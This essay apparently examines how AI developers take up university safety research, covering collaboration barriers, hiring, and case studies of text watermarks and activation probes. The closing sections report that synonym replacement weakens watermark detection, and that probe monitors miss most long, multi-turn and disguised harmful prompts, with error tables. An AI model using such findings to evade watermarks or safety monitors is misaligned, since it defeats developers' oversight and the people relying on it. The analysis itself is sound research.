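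Companies that worked with a university were also more likely to launch a product ahead of competitors. The increase is about 8 percentage points in the paper's results table and conclusion, but 10.7 in one place in the text. The claim that university partners raised the share of sales from such products is weaker, because the text describes a strong positive link while the coefficients in the sales table are negative.

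Hewitt-Dundas and her co-authors write that their results "do not resolve the two-worlds paradox", but that experienced firms may be better able to deal with part of it. Judging by their figures, the useful experience seems to be mostly experience with universities, so a company that is good at working with consultants and customers still has most of the learning to do.

### The academics' side

Academics also complain about working with companies. In 2012, Tartari, Salter and D'Este used a large set of data on British academics and found that conflicts with companies over research topics and the timing of disclosure were common. Academics saw lower barriers if they had worked in industry, had collaborated with it before, or trusted their industrial partners. The finding on trust matches what the firms said. The lower barriers may also reflect who takes part, because an academic who dislikes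 companies is less likely to have worked for one.

*Knowledge transfer in university–industry research partnerships* (de Wit-de Vries, Dolfsma and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 35 papers chosen from about 890. The evidence was mixed on whether experience reduces differences in what the partners know. Two studies found that it did not, while another found that a firm can build up a shared understanding over time. The evidence was better for differences in goals, where experience with the same partner led to more realistic expectations.

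Several of their findings help explain why a grant alone may not get research used:

- Partners often miss their differences in the early "honeymoon" stage. The trouble starts later, when they have to choose exact questions and methods.
- Written reports do little to pass on results. People treat them as material for the archive and prefer meetings, calls and informal emails.
- Someone at the company with the right background has to receive the findings, and finding that person takes time.
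- Skills and know-how that nobody has written down pass between people who work together, so exchanges of staff and students help.

If the review is right, the quarterly emails from Fast Grants winners would rarely have led anyone at OpenAI to try a method. The office hours and the shared Slack workspace would have been more likely to do so, as long as OpenAI's staff took part.

The review also reports that firms worry that academics see them mainly as a source of cash, or that a professor who works with several companies will accidentally reveal something to a competitor. Both worries are easy to imagine in AI, where a few companies fund many of the same people.

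### Which barriers matter for AI safety

The company funding programmes keep transaction-related barriers low. The Fast Grants came with very few conditions, and even the AI Safety Fund's stricter terms come in a standard agreement, which can save months of negotiation.

These barriers are low partly because the two sides work together so little. A grant is more like a gift than like the joint projects that Bruneel and colleagues studied. If a developer wants to share unreleased models or confidential data, it will need contracts, and the university may have to complete its own approvals before work starts. The British survey gives some reason to expect this, since firms with more kinds of contact with universities reported more transaction-related barriers.

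Lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle in AI than in many industries. The large developers should have plenty of absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge, because they employ many researchers who do similar work. In the British survey, firms with a higher share of graduates reported fewer orientation-related barriers. However, absorptive capacity should make a paper easier for a developer to understand without giving the developer more reason to act on it.

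Staff moving between universities and companies should also help, if Tartari and colleagues are right about industrial experience. But Strauss and colleagues found little co-authorship, so a shared background does not seem enough to produce shared projects, at least not ones that lead to a joint paper.

Trust is harder to judge. In AI safety it probably depends on a few people who know each other, and those people change jobs. After OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, its experience of funding universities would have been little help to a professor who no longer knew whom to contact there.

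### A two-year grant against the pace of new models

Differences in timescale are an old complaint, but they are unusually severe in AI. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leading model from February 2024 through June 2026. That is 29 months, so the lead changed about every seven weeks on average. If the pace holds, projects of different lengths would see roughly this many changes:

| Project | Length | Changes of leading model |
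|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months | 3 |
| AI Safety Fund project | Up to a year | Up to 7 |
| Two-year grant | Two years | 14 |
| Two-year grant, plus six months to apply and six to publish | Three years | 21 |

A university group might spend a two-year grant studying the weaknesses of today's best model. By the end of the grant, the best model will have changed about 14 times, and the developer may have fixed the weaknesses or replaced the original model. A company engineer who reads the paper will want to know whether the result holds for the model due next month, but the group will probably have spent its money and be unable to find out.

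The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it covers the whole field, while a group that works with one developer has to keep up only with that developer's models. A new leading model may also be much like the one it replaced. If successive leading models are trained in similar ways, a finding about that training could still hold after the lead has changed many times.

How long a result stays useful depends on the kind of research. A phrase that tricks a model into giving dangerous answers may stop working as soon as the developer learns of it. A test stays useful longer, until models score too well on it or have seen the questions in training. A theory of why training produces deceptive models, if someone finds one, could apply to many generations of models, which is a reason to pay universities for slow work.

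Funders could hold back some money and model credits until the end of a grant, so that grantees can repeat their main experiment on the newest models before they publish. This would be better than shortening grants, which favours projects that are easy to finish. A group that has to hire a doctoral student cannot do much in five months. Repeating the experiment would be cheap for a test, but it would cost far more for a method that changes how a developer trains a model, and the developer would probably have to do that work itself.

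Research can also arrive too late for a company's release schedule. If a team settles on its safeguards in March and releases the model in June, a good paper published in April will have to wait for the next model. Academic calendars aren't set around model releases, and outsiders seldom know a developer's schedule. A contact inside the company could tell a research group that preliminary results in February would be more useful than a polished article in September.

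### Whether academic incentives suit safety work

The priority rule, which rewards the first demonstration of an idea, is the main reason to doubt that universities are the right place for this research. A developer needs to know whether the idea works on a much larger model, what it costs to run and how it fails, but answering those questions is less likely to build an academic's reputation. Likewise, an academic can publish a new benchmark, whereas keeping an old one up to date is mostly maintenance. Competition for credit also gives academics a reason to present a method at its best, which leaves the developer's staff to discover the problems.

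A university researcher can win credit by showing that a company's safeguard does not work. The company's own staff may find the same flaw, but they have less to gain from making it public. Hewitt-Dundas and her co-authors note that universities generally have little commercial incentive to cheat their partners. That should make academics useful judges of safety claims, although those who hope for another grant from the same developer have a reason to avoid criticizing it.

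Academics can also work on questions that no product team would have time for. OpenAI funds outsiders to do conceptual work partly because of this difference in orientation.

Academic incentives therefore suit safety work such as finding flaws, testing other people's claims and developing ideas that may take years much better than they suit the engineering that turns a promising method into a dependable part of a product. A university group that wants its method adopted needs someone else to do that engineering. One study in the review by de Wit-de Vries and colleagues found that, when firms and universities set up a project, the quality of the research mattered less than whether the results would be ready to use. If developers choose in the same way, they will often pick a modest method with working code over a better one that exists only as a paper.

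### Research that may bring no sales

Most of the evidence on universities and firms concerns new products. Hewitt-Dundas and colleagues measured success by whether a firm launched a product before its competitors and how much it sold. The chance of making money gave the firms in their survey a reason to tolerate a slow university.

Safety research often lacks that reward. A safeguard can delay a release, raise the cost of every answer or refuse requests that a paying customer thinks are harmless. Much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product, such as those who would otherwise have been victims of an attack. A developer may agree with a university group about the danger and still decide that the method's drawbacks are too great. Better communication, trust or a simpler contract would not change that. A company might also adopt ten safety methods from universities without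 affecting the sales figures that innovation researchers rely on.

The lack of sales can make collaboration easier in other ways. Partners are less likely to fight over royalties if there are none. Companies also have less reason to hide a safety method from competitors if an accident at one would damage them all, which may be part of why rivals pay into the AI Safety Fund together. But Hewitt-Dundas and her co-authors also note that firms may see little commercial value in knowledge they cannot protect, however useful it is. A developer may therefore be happy to share a method but unwilling to pay its engineers to finish it.

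Some safety work helps sales. A bank that buys an AI system wants it to follow instructions and keep customers' data private, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt a university method that improves either, much as they would with any other invention. The bank is unlikely to ask whether the next model might deceive the people who train it. Developers need a different reason to adopt research on that question, such as a law, the fear of a scandal or their own belief that the danger is real.

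## How university science enters companies: papers, people and inventions

Even a developer with good reason to use outside research needs staff who can find it, understand it and make it work on the company's own models. University science can reach the company through a paper its staff read, a person it hires or an invention it licenses. Economists have studied all three routes, mostly in industries that patent what they make, and have better evidence for the value of hiring people than for that of papers alone.

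### Why a company needs its own researchers

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company's ability to use outside knowledge, which they called its absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the company already knows. They started from the psychological finding that people take in new facts more easily when they can connect them to something familiar. For instance, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students whose first language was LISP.

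Cohen and Levinthal argued that a company's own research produces findings and also makes the company better at using other people's. A company that closes a laboratory because universities do the same work for free may therefore lose the ability to use what the universities discover. They also warned that a company that neglects a field early may be unable to catch up later.

Suppose a university group publishes a method for detecting lying from a model's internal activity. An engineer who has built similar detectors will suspect that the method may stop working after the next round of training, and will know how to check. A company without such an engineer can read the same paper and learn almost nothing about whether to use the method.

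Besides hiring clever people, a company has to spread knowledge among its employees. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues. A gatekeeper helps only if those colleagues know enough to understand the translation. AI safety changes quickly, and nobody can predict which team will need a finding. For fields like this, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many employees to outside work instead of relying on one gatekeeper.

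They also count knowing who knows what, inside and outside the company, as part of absorptive capacity. By that definition, OpenAI probably lost some absorptive capacity when it dissolved its Superalignment team, even though it still employed other safety researchers.

A strong research staff can make a company worse at adopting outside research. People who work closely together develop a specialised shared language, which speeds up their own work but can shut out ideas from elsewhere (the "not-invented-here" syndrome). Cohen and Levinthal cite research in which project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. The largest AI developers are vulnerable to this because they can often afford to build their own version of a university method. High staff turnover has drawbacks, but it should help by bringing in people who still read what their former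 colleagues publish.

### Academic and company papers on the same discovery

A company's staff cannot use a paper they never notice. Testing whether they overlook academic work unfairly is hard because academics and companies usually study different things. An inventor might ignore a university paper because it came from a university or because it was too theoretical to help.

In *Made in Academia*, Bikard (2018) looked for discoveries that a university team and a company team had published at almost the same time. He called such papers "twins". In one case, researchers at Millennium Pharmaceuticals and at Rockefeller University separately reported that a mutation in the receptor for leptin, a hormone, explained why a strain of diabetic mice was obese. The company X-Ceptor later patented a method of treating obesity and other diseases, and its patent cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

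To find more twins, Bikard used the fact that scientists cite two papers side by side when they think both teams deserve equal credit. He searched the references of 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals for pairs of papers with no author in common, published no more than a calendar year apart, that the articles usually cited together and, when they did, always side by side. Only 49 of the 720 pairs he found joined a company paper with an academic one. Some of those pairs overlapped, so they covered 39 discoveries described in 90 papers.

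The twin papers were very similar. They came out 2.2 months apart on average, and journals published 24 of the 39 sets back to back. Bikard also hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare anonymised copies. The academic papers were more detailed than the company papers, but he found no significant difference in clarity, sophistication or practical emphasis.

He then examined 479 patents that cited at least one of the twins, leaving out any from an organisation where one of the papers' authors worked. He compared the twins within each patent, so differences in how much science inventors read could not distort the result. When inventors did not cite all the twins, they were twice as likely to cite the company's paper as the academic one.

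Overall, inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper. A simplified example with 100 patents shows where the figure comes from. In about 43, the inventors cite both papers. The other 57 divide two to one, so 38 cite only the company's paper and 19 only the university's. The company's paper gets 81 citations and the university's gets 62, which is 23% fewer.

Bikard tested several other explanations:

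- **Personal connections.** The gap remained after he removed every patent whose inventors had ever written a paper with one of the twins' authors.
- **Prestige.** Papers from ten of the most prominent universities, including Harvard, MIT and Stanford, suffered as well.
- **The inventors' own employer.** Inventors at universities also favoured the company's paper, though the evidence for them was weaker than for inventors at companies.

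The gap appeared to shrink in the years after publication, which fits the idea that inventors use a paper's origin as a clue while they are still unsure whether the result is right.

Bikard's 50 interviews support this reading. Inventors who cited only one twin said they had cited the first that came to mind, so the citations are a fair measure of attention. Many trusted company papers more than university papers. One biotechnology scientist told him that "in academia, the end game is to get the paper published", whereas a company that builds a drug on a false result will eventually fail. The distrust has some basis, since Bikard cites estimates that other researchers could reproduce only between 11% and 49% of academic studies. He does not claim that inventors should give universities more attention.

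His sample is small and comes mostly from the life sciences. Each discovery also had a company paper to back up the academic one, which may have made inventors trust the academic paper more.

AI developers have less need than drug companies to rely on a paper's origin. If an academic group publishes a safety test with working code, an engineer can often run it the same day, whereas a drug company may need months to repeat an experiment. But a developer may have good reason to prefer a rival's paper on training methods, because the rival probably tried its method on a much larger model. To convince developers that its method works at that scale, an academic group needs evidence from larger models more than publicity. Bikard suggests replication by third parties, which a developer or a fund could pay for.

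Researchers could repeat his study using AI safety papers. The studies of data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues and by Anthropic are nearly twins. With enough such pairs, researchers could also compare twins where a developer had funded only one of the teams. If developers used the funded team's work more often, the content of the research could not explain the difference. This would test the effect of a grant better than following funded projects alone.

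### Location and personal contacts

Where academics work also affects whether companies notice their research. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Bikard and Marx (2019) tracked citations from company patents to more than 10 million academic articles. Papers from hubs, places where companies in one technical field do a lot of their patenting, were of higher quality by the usual measures and more applied. Even after accounting for those differences, they were twice as likely as other papers to be cited in a company patent.

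Papers from hubs could still be more useful in ways that the data did not capture, so Bikard and Marx also compared papers that reported the same discovery. Across 147 simultaneous discoveries published in 316 academic articles, companies again favoured the paper from the hub. The hub papers were not written in a more applied style than the others, and co-authorship between academics and company scientists did not explain the preference. Informal contact may explain part of it, because the effect was stronger for hubs that hosted more Gordon Research Conferences, which bring academic and industry scientists together.

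Most of the companies that cited hub papers were not based nearby. Bikard and Marx suggest that inventors from elsewhere often travel to hubs and hear about local work there. A university group in a hub can therefore become better known to companies everywhere.

*Harnessing Academic Science for Corporate Technology*, a more recent study in *Organization Science*, examines personal contacts directly by mapping the connections between nearly all the academic life scientists and company inventors named on American patents. It also compares cases in which independent academic teams made the same discovery. Close connections, with at most one person between the inventor and the academic, helped companies use academic science. But the benefit depended heavily on whether the inventors were active in research themselves and knew the relevant science. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, because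 academic contacts are of little use to inventors who cannot understand the academics' research.

Personal ties may matter most over long distances. *When Global Pipelines Generate Novelty* (2026), a working paper on the drug company AstraZeneca, links earlier social ties to more novel results in the company's international collaborations with academics, but not in its domestic ones. Collaborators in the same country may have other ways of getting to know each other.

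If AI safety works the same way, a group at Berkeley or Stanford has an advantage over an equally good one in Toronto or at Morgan State. Its members can meet developers' staff at seminars and parties, and visitors from other companies will hear about its work. The Berkeley workspace for OpenAI's safety fellows adds to that advantage. Travel money and a few months in a city where developers are based could improve a distant group's chances of having its work adopted more than a slightly larger research budget would.

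### The effects of papers, graduates and university patents

Comparing twin papers shows which one inventors notice, but not whether companies would innovate less if universities published less. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied this second question in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, using data on publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015. They considered university publications, PhD graduates and patents separately. *Management Science* has since accepted a revised version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation* (Freeman News, *Research Notes*, April 2026).

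A simple comparison would mislead. A breakthrough in gene sequencing might lead both universities and drug companies to do more genetics, even if neither learned anything from the other. Arora and his co-authors needed changes in university research that had nothing to do with technology, and they found them in American politics. Subcommittees of Congress decide how much money federal agencies get, and the political make-up of those subcommittees changes. The 2023 version used these changes in four steps:

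1. Predict each agency's research budget from the political make-up of its subcommittee.
2. Work out which agencies pay for which university research, partly from the acknowledgements in papers.
3. Match the research to companies. For publications they used the scientific fields in which a company had published, and for patents the technologies in which it had patented. For graduates, an algorithm compared the text of PhD dissertations with the text of the company's patents.
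4. Check whether the companies most exposed to a change in budgets then changed their own research.

For example, a drug company probably depends more than a chip maker on fields that the National Institutes of Health funds. If the agency's budget rises because of politics rather than progress in medicine, the drug company gets more relevant university science. If it then does more research than the chip maker, the university science is a likely cause.

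The table gives the 2023 estimates for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out values are. The last column covers scientists listed in *American Men & Women of Science*, a biographical directory.

| What increased | Company patents | Company publications | Listed scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
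| Relevant university publications | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

More PhD graduates led companies to do more research and raised their profits, presumably because companies found it easier or cheaper to hire the people they needed. More university patents led companies to do less research and lowered their profits. A company can license a university's invention instead of making its own, but a start-up can also license it and become a competitor. Because profits fell, Arora and colleagues concluded that competition had the stronger effect.

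The finding on publications is the most surprising, and the researchers have softened it. In 2023 they wrote that advances in abstract knowledge brought "little or no response" from companies. In the *Management Science* abstract, they write that publications, on average, bring little direct response at the time. They add that the pattern varies a lot, with more benefit in the life sciences and among companies near the technology frontier. The 2023 version had already noted the exception for the life sciences and reported that companies at the frontier gained more from PhD graduates than other companies did.

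Leading AI developers are at the frontier of their technology, so the average probably understates how much they get from papers. The 2023 version describes AI as an exception to large companies' general retreat from scientific research. Companies' share of papers at one leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. Companies that do this much research should also be good at using research done by others.

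The knowledge in publications may still be useful despite their weak result. A doctoral student may spend five years learning from a field's papers and then take that knowledge to a company, but the estimates would count the benefit under graduates. The benefit of a paper that becomes useful only ten years later would also be hard to detect.

These results suggest that a developer that wants to use more university safety research would benefit more from funding doctoral students than from funding papers. OpenAI's Fast Grants included some fellowships for graduate students. But the estimates come from changes in large federal budgets, and a company's grant to a single laboratory may have different effects. The estimates also measure a company's patents, papers and scientists, which don't show whether its products became safer.

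### Why patents miss AI safety research

Most of these studies use patents to detect the influence of science. That works fairly well for drugs, but it would miss most adoption in AI safety, where people seem to patent little of their work. There appears to be no reliable count of these patents.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but safety researchers usually want every developer to use theirs. Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce because companies train their models in private, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had copied a method.

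Much adoption would not appear in patents because it involves no invention. For example, a developer might run a university benchmark before each release, or change its rules on which medical questions a chatbot should answer.

Patents are also slow. Bikard counted patents granted within five years of a paper's publication, which is a reasonable window for a drug. In that time, an AI developer could adopt a safeguard, use it in several models and drop it.

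Even where patents are common, they give an incomplete record. Bikard and Marx note that patents directly cite fewer than 5% of academic papers. But a study they cite could connect about 80% of science and engineering papers to a patent through a chain of citations, in which a patent cites one paper, that paper cites another, and so on. Academic safety research may reach developers indirectly too. A professor's idea might inspire a company's paper, and a second company might adopt the method from that paper without hearing of the professor.

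Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2024), in *Standing on the shoulders of science*, found that patents were more valuable the more closely they built on science, with a difference of between 5.0% and 18.3% within the same firm. A company that sells patented products therefore has a financial reason to look for useful academic work, but a developer gets no such premium from a free safety method.

Free university safety research may still replace company research, as university patents have been found to do. If a university offers a good free test for dangerous chemistry knowledge, a developer has less reason to build its own. That saves work, but it could also lead the developer to employ fewer safety researchers, which would leave it less able to judge later outside research.

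### Why citations do not show adoption

Without patents, the obvious alternative is to count citations between papers. Strauss and colleagues did this for research on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of the authors worked there. Their totals cover all subjects, including safety:

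| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google DeepMind accounts for the companies' lead in total citations. The other four companies together had about 50,000 citations, fewer than the six universities. But every company had more citations per paper than any of the universities, and this advantage remained after Strauss and his co-authors adjusted for subject. A university paper had less than a 2% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with around 9% for a company paper.

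The companies' lead in citations was even larger in safety research. The true lead may be larger still, because one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seems to be missing from the data.

These figures show how much attention companies' research gets. They do not show how much university research the companies use, for several reasons:

- The totals do not distinguish between readers. A citation of a Stanford paper could come from an OpenAI engineer, a student in Seoul or another professor at Stanford.
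- People cite papers for many purposes. Some cite a company's paper because they used the model it describes, and others because they think it is wrong.
- A developer can adopt a method without publishing anything about it, and then there is nothing to cite.

Strauss and his co-authors add that citations do not measure originality. In many areas, academics may establish an idea and companies then refine it. Later researchers may cite only the company's version, because it is newer and comes with results from a larger model. A university could therefore have few citations even if every developer uses methods that originated there.

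A more useful approach would be to calculate, for each year, what share of the outside work cited in a developer's safety papers and system cards came from universities. Changes in that share would show whether the developer was giving academics more or less attention, although the citations would only show what its staff had noticed.

### Hiring researchers

Hiring avoids several of these obstacles. A new employee brings know-how that never made it into a paper, such as which settings matter and which experiments failed. They can also try their method on unreleased models and explain it to colleagues. Hsu, Hsu and Zhou (2016), in *Industry University Collaboration*, found that firms that worked more with universities produced more and better patents. The evidence suggested that this was due to both the knowledge the firms acquired and the people they recruited.

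Strauss and his co-authors infer from hiring decisions that researchers move constantly between universities and AI companies. They give no count, so their work does not show how many of these researchers specialised in safety or how long they stayed.

Hiring new PhD graduates is the simplest way for a company to bring in people from universities. A graduate who wrote a dissertation on detecting deception in models could rebuild the detector for a developer within months. But the developer decides what the graduate works on, and it may have hired them for their general ability and put them on a coding product. In that case, hiring them does not bring the detector into the company.

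Professors can also take leave to work at a company for a year or so. They learn which problems its staff worry about and which academic methods the staff have already rejected, something outsiders can rarely find out. When they return, they can steer their students towards research the company could use, although they may have signed agreements that stop them from explaining why.

A dual post at a university and a company makes the connection between them permanent. Yann LeCun, for example, worked for Facebook, later Meta, for more than a decade while he was a professor at New York University. Someone in his position can recommend academic papers to the company's engineers and suggest company problems to doctoral students. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon sits on OpenAI's board, where he can question executives about safety, but board members do not normally add new methods to models.

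Fellowships can work as long job interviews. The company sees how someone works for several months before deciding whether to hire them, and the fellow learns whether the company takes their subject seriously. It is too early to judge OpenAI's Safety Fellowship on this basis. When its first fellows finish, OpenAI can easily publicise how many it hires, but the number will be hard to interpret because some would have joined without a fellowship. A better measure would be how many of the fellows' methods OpenAI still uses a year later, whether or not the fellows who developed them work there.

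Hiring also makes adoption harder to see. A developer that uses a method from a professor's paper may well cite the paper, but if it hires the professor's student, who improves the method at the company, the final version may look like the company's own work. The more a developer relies on hiring, the less its published references will show of what it took from universities.

### What universities lose

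Hiring that benefits companies may hurt universities, and how much depends on who leaves. Universities expect many of their PhD students to work elsewhere, so a graduate joining a developer is a normal outcome. A professor's departure can also reduce the number of future graduates. If that professor would have trained one safety researcher a year for the next 15 years, the developer gains one experienced person and the field loses up to 15 new ones, unless the university finds a replacement or the students find another supervisor.

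Evidence from other fields on part-time involvement is mixed. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, cite research that found life scientists published 19% fewer papers a year after becoming involved with companies through an American programme for small businesses. But their own study compared the lead academics behind 33 simultaneous discoveries, each made by one academic team that had worked with a company and another that had not. Those with a company partner went on to publish about 50% more on the same subject, after weighting papers by citations, and took out fewer patents.

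They favour a division of labour as the explanation, with the company handling the commercial side and the academics free to do science. The academics with company partners had not published more than the others before the discovery, so they were probably not just better scientists already. Company money alone did not explain the difference either. The benefit came mainly from discoveries with commercial promise and from partnerships with established firms, not start-ups. An academic who works on safety with a large developer has an established partner, but the discoveries often lack commercial promise.

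These academics also stayed at their universities, so the study is evidence for working with companies rather than moving to them. An AI safety researcher might gain in the same way, while staying at their university, from a joint project in which the developer's engineers handle the large-scale testing.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of what the public could lose. A professor with a dual post might publish more than ever and still avoid testing their employer's models, or test them and keep the worst results private. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either. An academic who hopes for another grant might do the same, but a professor on the company's payroll has much more to lose.

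If universities get weaker, companies may do more of the research themselves. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025), a historical study, found that large American firms near the technological frontier were especially likely to invest in science where the country's universities lagged behind. The firms seem to have benefited from the investment. Somebody would still make the discoveries, which would be reassuring in most industries, but in AI safety developers would be left to check their own products, with fewer outsiders who knew enough to disagree.

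Recruiting new graduates therefore looks like the best option for everyone, provided that enough professors stay at universities to train them. Fixed periods of leave are a reasonable second choice if the professor keeps the right to publish and returns to the university. Permanent moves by senior academics help the company that hires them but do the most damage to independent research. A developer could reduce the damage by paying the university for a replacement post, with no say over who gets it, so that the new professor would have no obligation to the company. This would cost little compared with what developers spend on computing.

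## How a safety method moves from a university paper into a product

Text watermarks, activation probes and direct preference optimisation all have roots in university research, and AI developers now use all three. The academic papers came out before the main safety funds existed. The first of these funds started in October 2023, so the AI Safety Fund, the Fast Grants and the Alignment Project cannot have paid for the papers, though a company may have supported the researchers in some other way. Developers had to do a lot more work on each method before it suited a product.

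### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words a model chooses. Readers cannot see it, but someone with a secret key can test for it to estimate whether the model wrote the text.

The best-known academic version comes from the University of Maryland, where Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, built on the way a model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a score. The watermark takes four steps:

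1. A function uses the key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and changes as the text goes on.
2. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model picks its next token as usual, so green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.
4. To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

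A stricter version bans red tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that this can spoil the text where only one word fits. Giving green tokens a bonus instead mostly avoids the problem. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of "grey" from 50% to 88%. But if the right word is red and has a 99.9% chance, the same bonus raises the chance of a green alternative from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

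The detector then applies a one-proportion z-test, which *STAMP Your Content* (2025) also uses with this scheme. If the two lists are equally long, an unmarked text of T tokens should have about T/2 green ones. For a text with G green tokens, the test gives:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

A text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a z-score of 4.2. Only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain at least that many. A text with 13 green tokens out of 20 has the same share but a z-score of just 1.3, and about one in eight unmarked texts of that length would contain at least that many. This makes short texts hard to judge. A bigger bonus or a shorter green list makes the watermark easier to find in them, but Kirchenbauer and his co-authors warn that it can distort the writing.

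Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave from the University of Texas at Austin, had proposed a different approach in 2022 while he worked at OpenAI. His scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of randomness. For each possible token, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then raises r to the power of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and picks the token with the highest result. Averaged over many keys, the software picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. A detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high values of r.

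OpenAI did not release a tool based on this work. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, a company survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use the service less if it watermarked their text. OpenAI also worried about false accusations. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 10,000 of every million essays that students wrote themselves.

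Google DeepMind published its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens and chooses among them in a knockout tournament, using scores derived from the watermark key. To test the effect on users, Google served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and compared how often people gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google found no statistically significant difference, and that raters who compared the two kinds of answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This was good evidence against the objection that a watermark makes answers worse, but the tests did not measure whether detecting AI text helped anyone.

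Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. According to the law firm Bristows, the duty applied immediately to systems launched from 2 August 2026, while older ones had until 2 December. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU.

The law removed much of the commercial risk. A company that is the only one marking its text may lose customers to rivals, but every provider in the EU now has the same duty. OpenAI still has technical doubts. In its tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, Search Engine Journal reported. Partly because of such weaknesses, OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, according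 to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. Outside the EU, OpenAI offers the watermark only to customers who use its API, and it is off by default.

Developers added the text watermark by changing the software that picks each token, so they did not have to retrain their models. They also had to build a detector and decide who could use it. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with a text watermark. Anthropic warned that the watermark may be unreliable on six older ones if customers change the settings that control how the model samples words.

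Customers also had objections. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy up a human draft could end up with an AI watermark on it. Anthropic replied that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own word choices for the watermark to be detected.

Outsiders have struggled to confirm the watermark without the key. One published test found no sign of it in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is marked. With fixed keys, the same preceding words always push the model towards the same choices, so *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) asked Claude models to write out a number and then pick one of four fruits, to see whether the number affected the pick. This redesigned test found a shift of 57 percentage points on Fable 5.1, but of only 7 and 12 points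 on two models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

He still called the result inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, which broke a rule he had set in advance. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift as large as Fable's. But after Anthropic marked the other two models, one of them developed a similar pattern with no refusals, which makes a real watermark more likely. Anthropic's own statements remain the best evidence of adoption, although regulators, journalists and independent researchers can now apply to use its detector.

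Universities deserve only part of the credit. Anthropic traces its method to Google DeepMind's paper and, before that, to Aaronson's proposal, and does not mention the Maryland group. Aaronson was a professor, but he made the proposal while working for OpenAI, and other companies put related methods into products before OpenAI did. The Maryland paper may well have influenced people at all of these companies, but no document shows any of them using its green lists, and the public descriptions of textGrain are too general to show where OpenAI got the idea.

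### Activation probes

As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit Alain and Bengio of the University of Montreal with introducing linear probes in 2016. Alain and Bengio wanted to find out what each layer of a neural network had learned, and other people later turned the idea into a safeguard.

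The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the prompt's n tokens, and w is a list of weights the probe learns from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If the score passes a threshold, the developer can block the request or send it for a closer check.

The main attraction of a probe is its low cost. It uses activations that the product's language model has already computed, whereas having a second, equally capable model read every prompt might double the cost of the service. Kramár and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

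The probes in earlier papers were not suited to Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The simplest probe averages over the whole prompt, and a short harmful request inside a huge file of code hardly changes that average, so the probe missed almost all such attacks. The table compares several monitors on attacks that were not in their training data. The last column also counts false alarms and gives them more weight than missed attacks, so it can be low even when a monitor misses many attacks.

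| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 99% | 63% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 36% | 43% | 3.5% |
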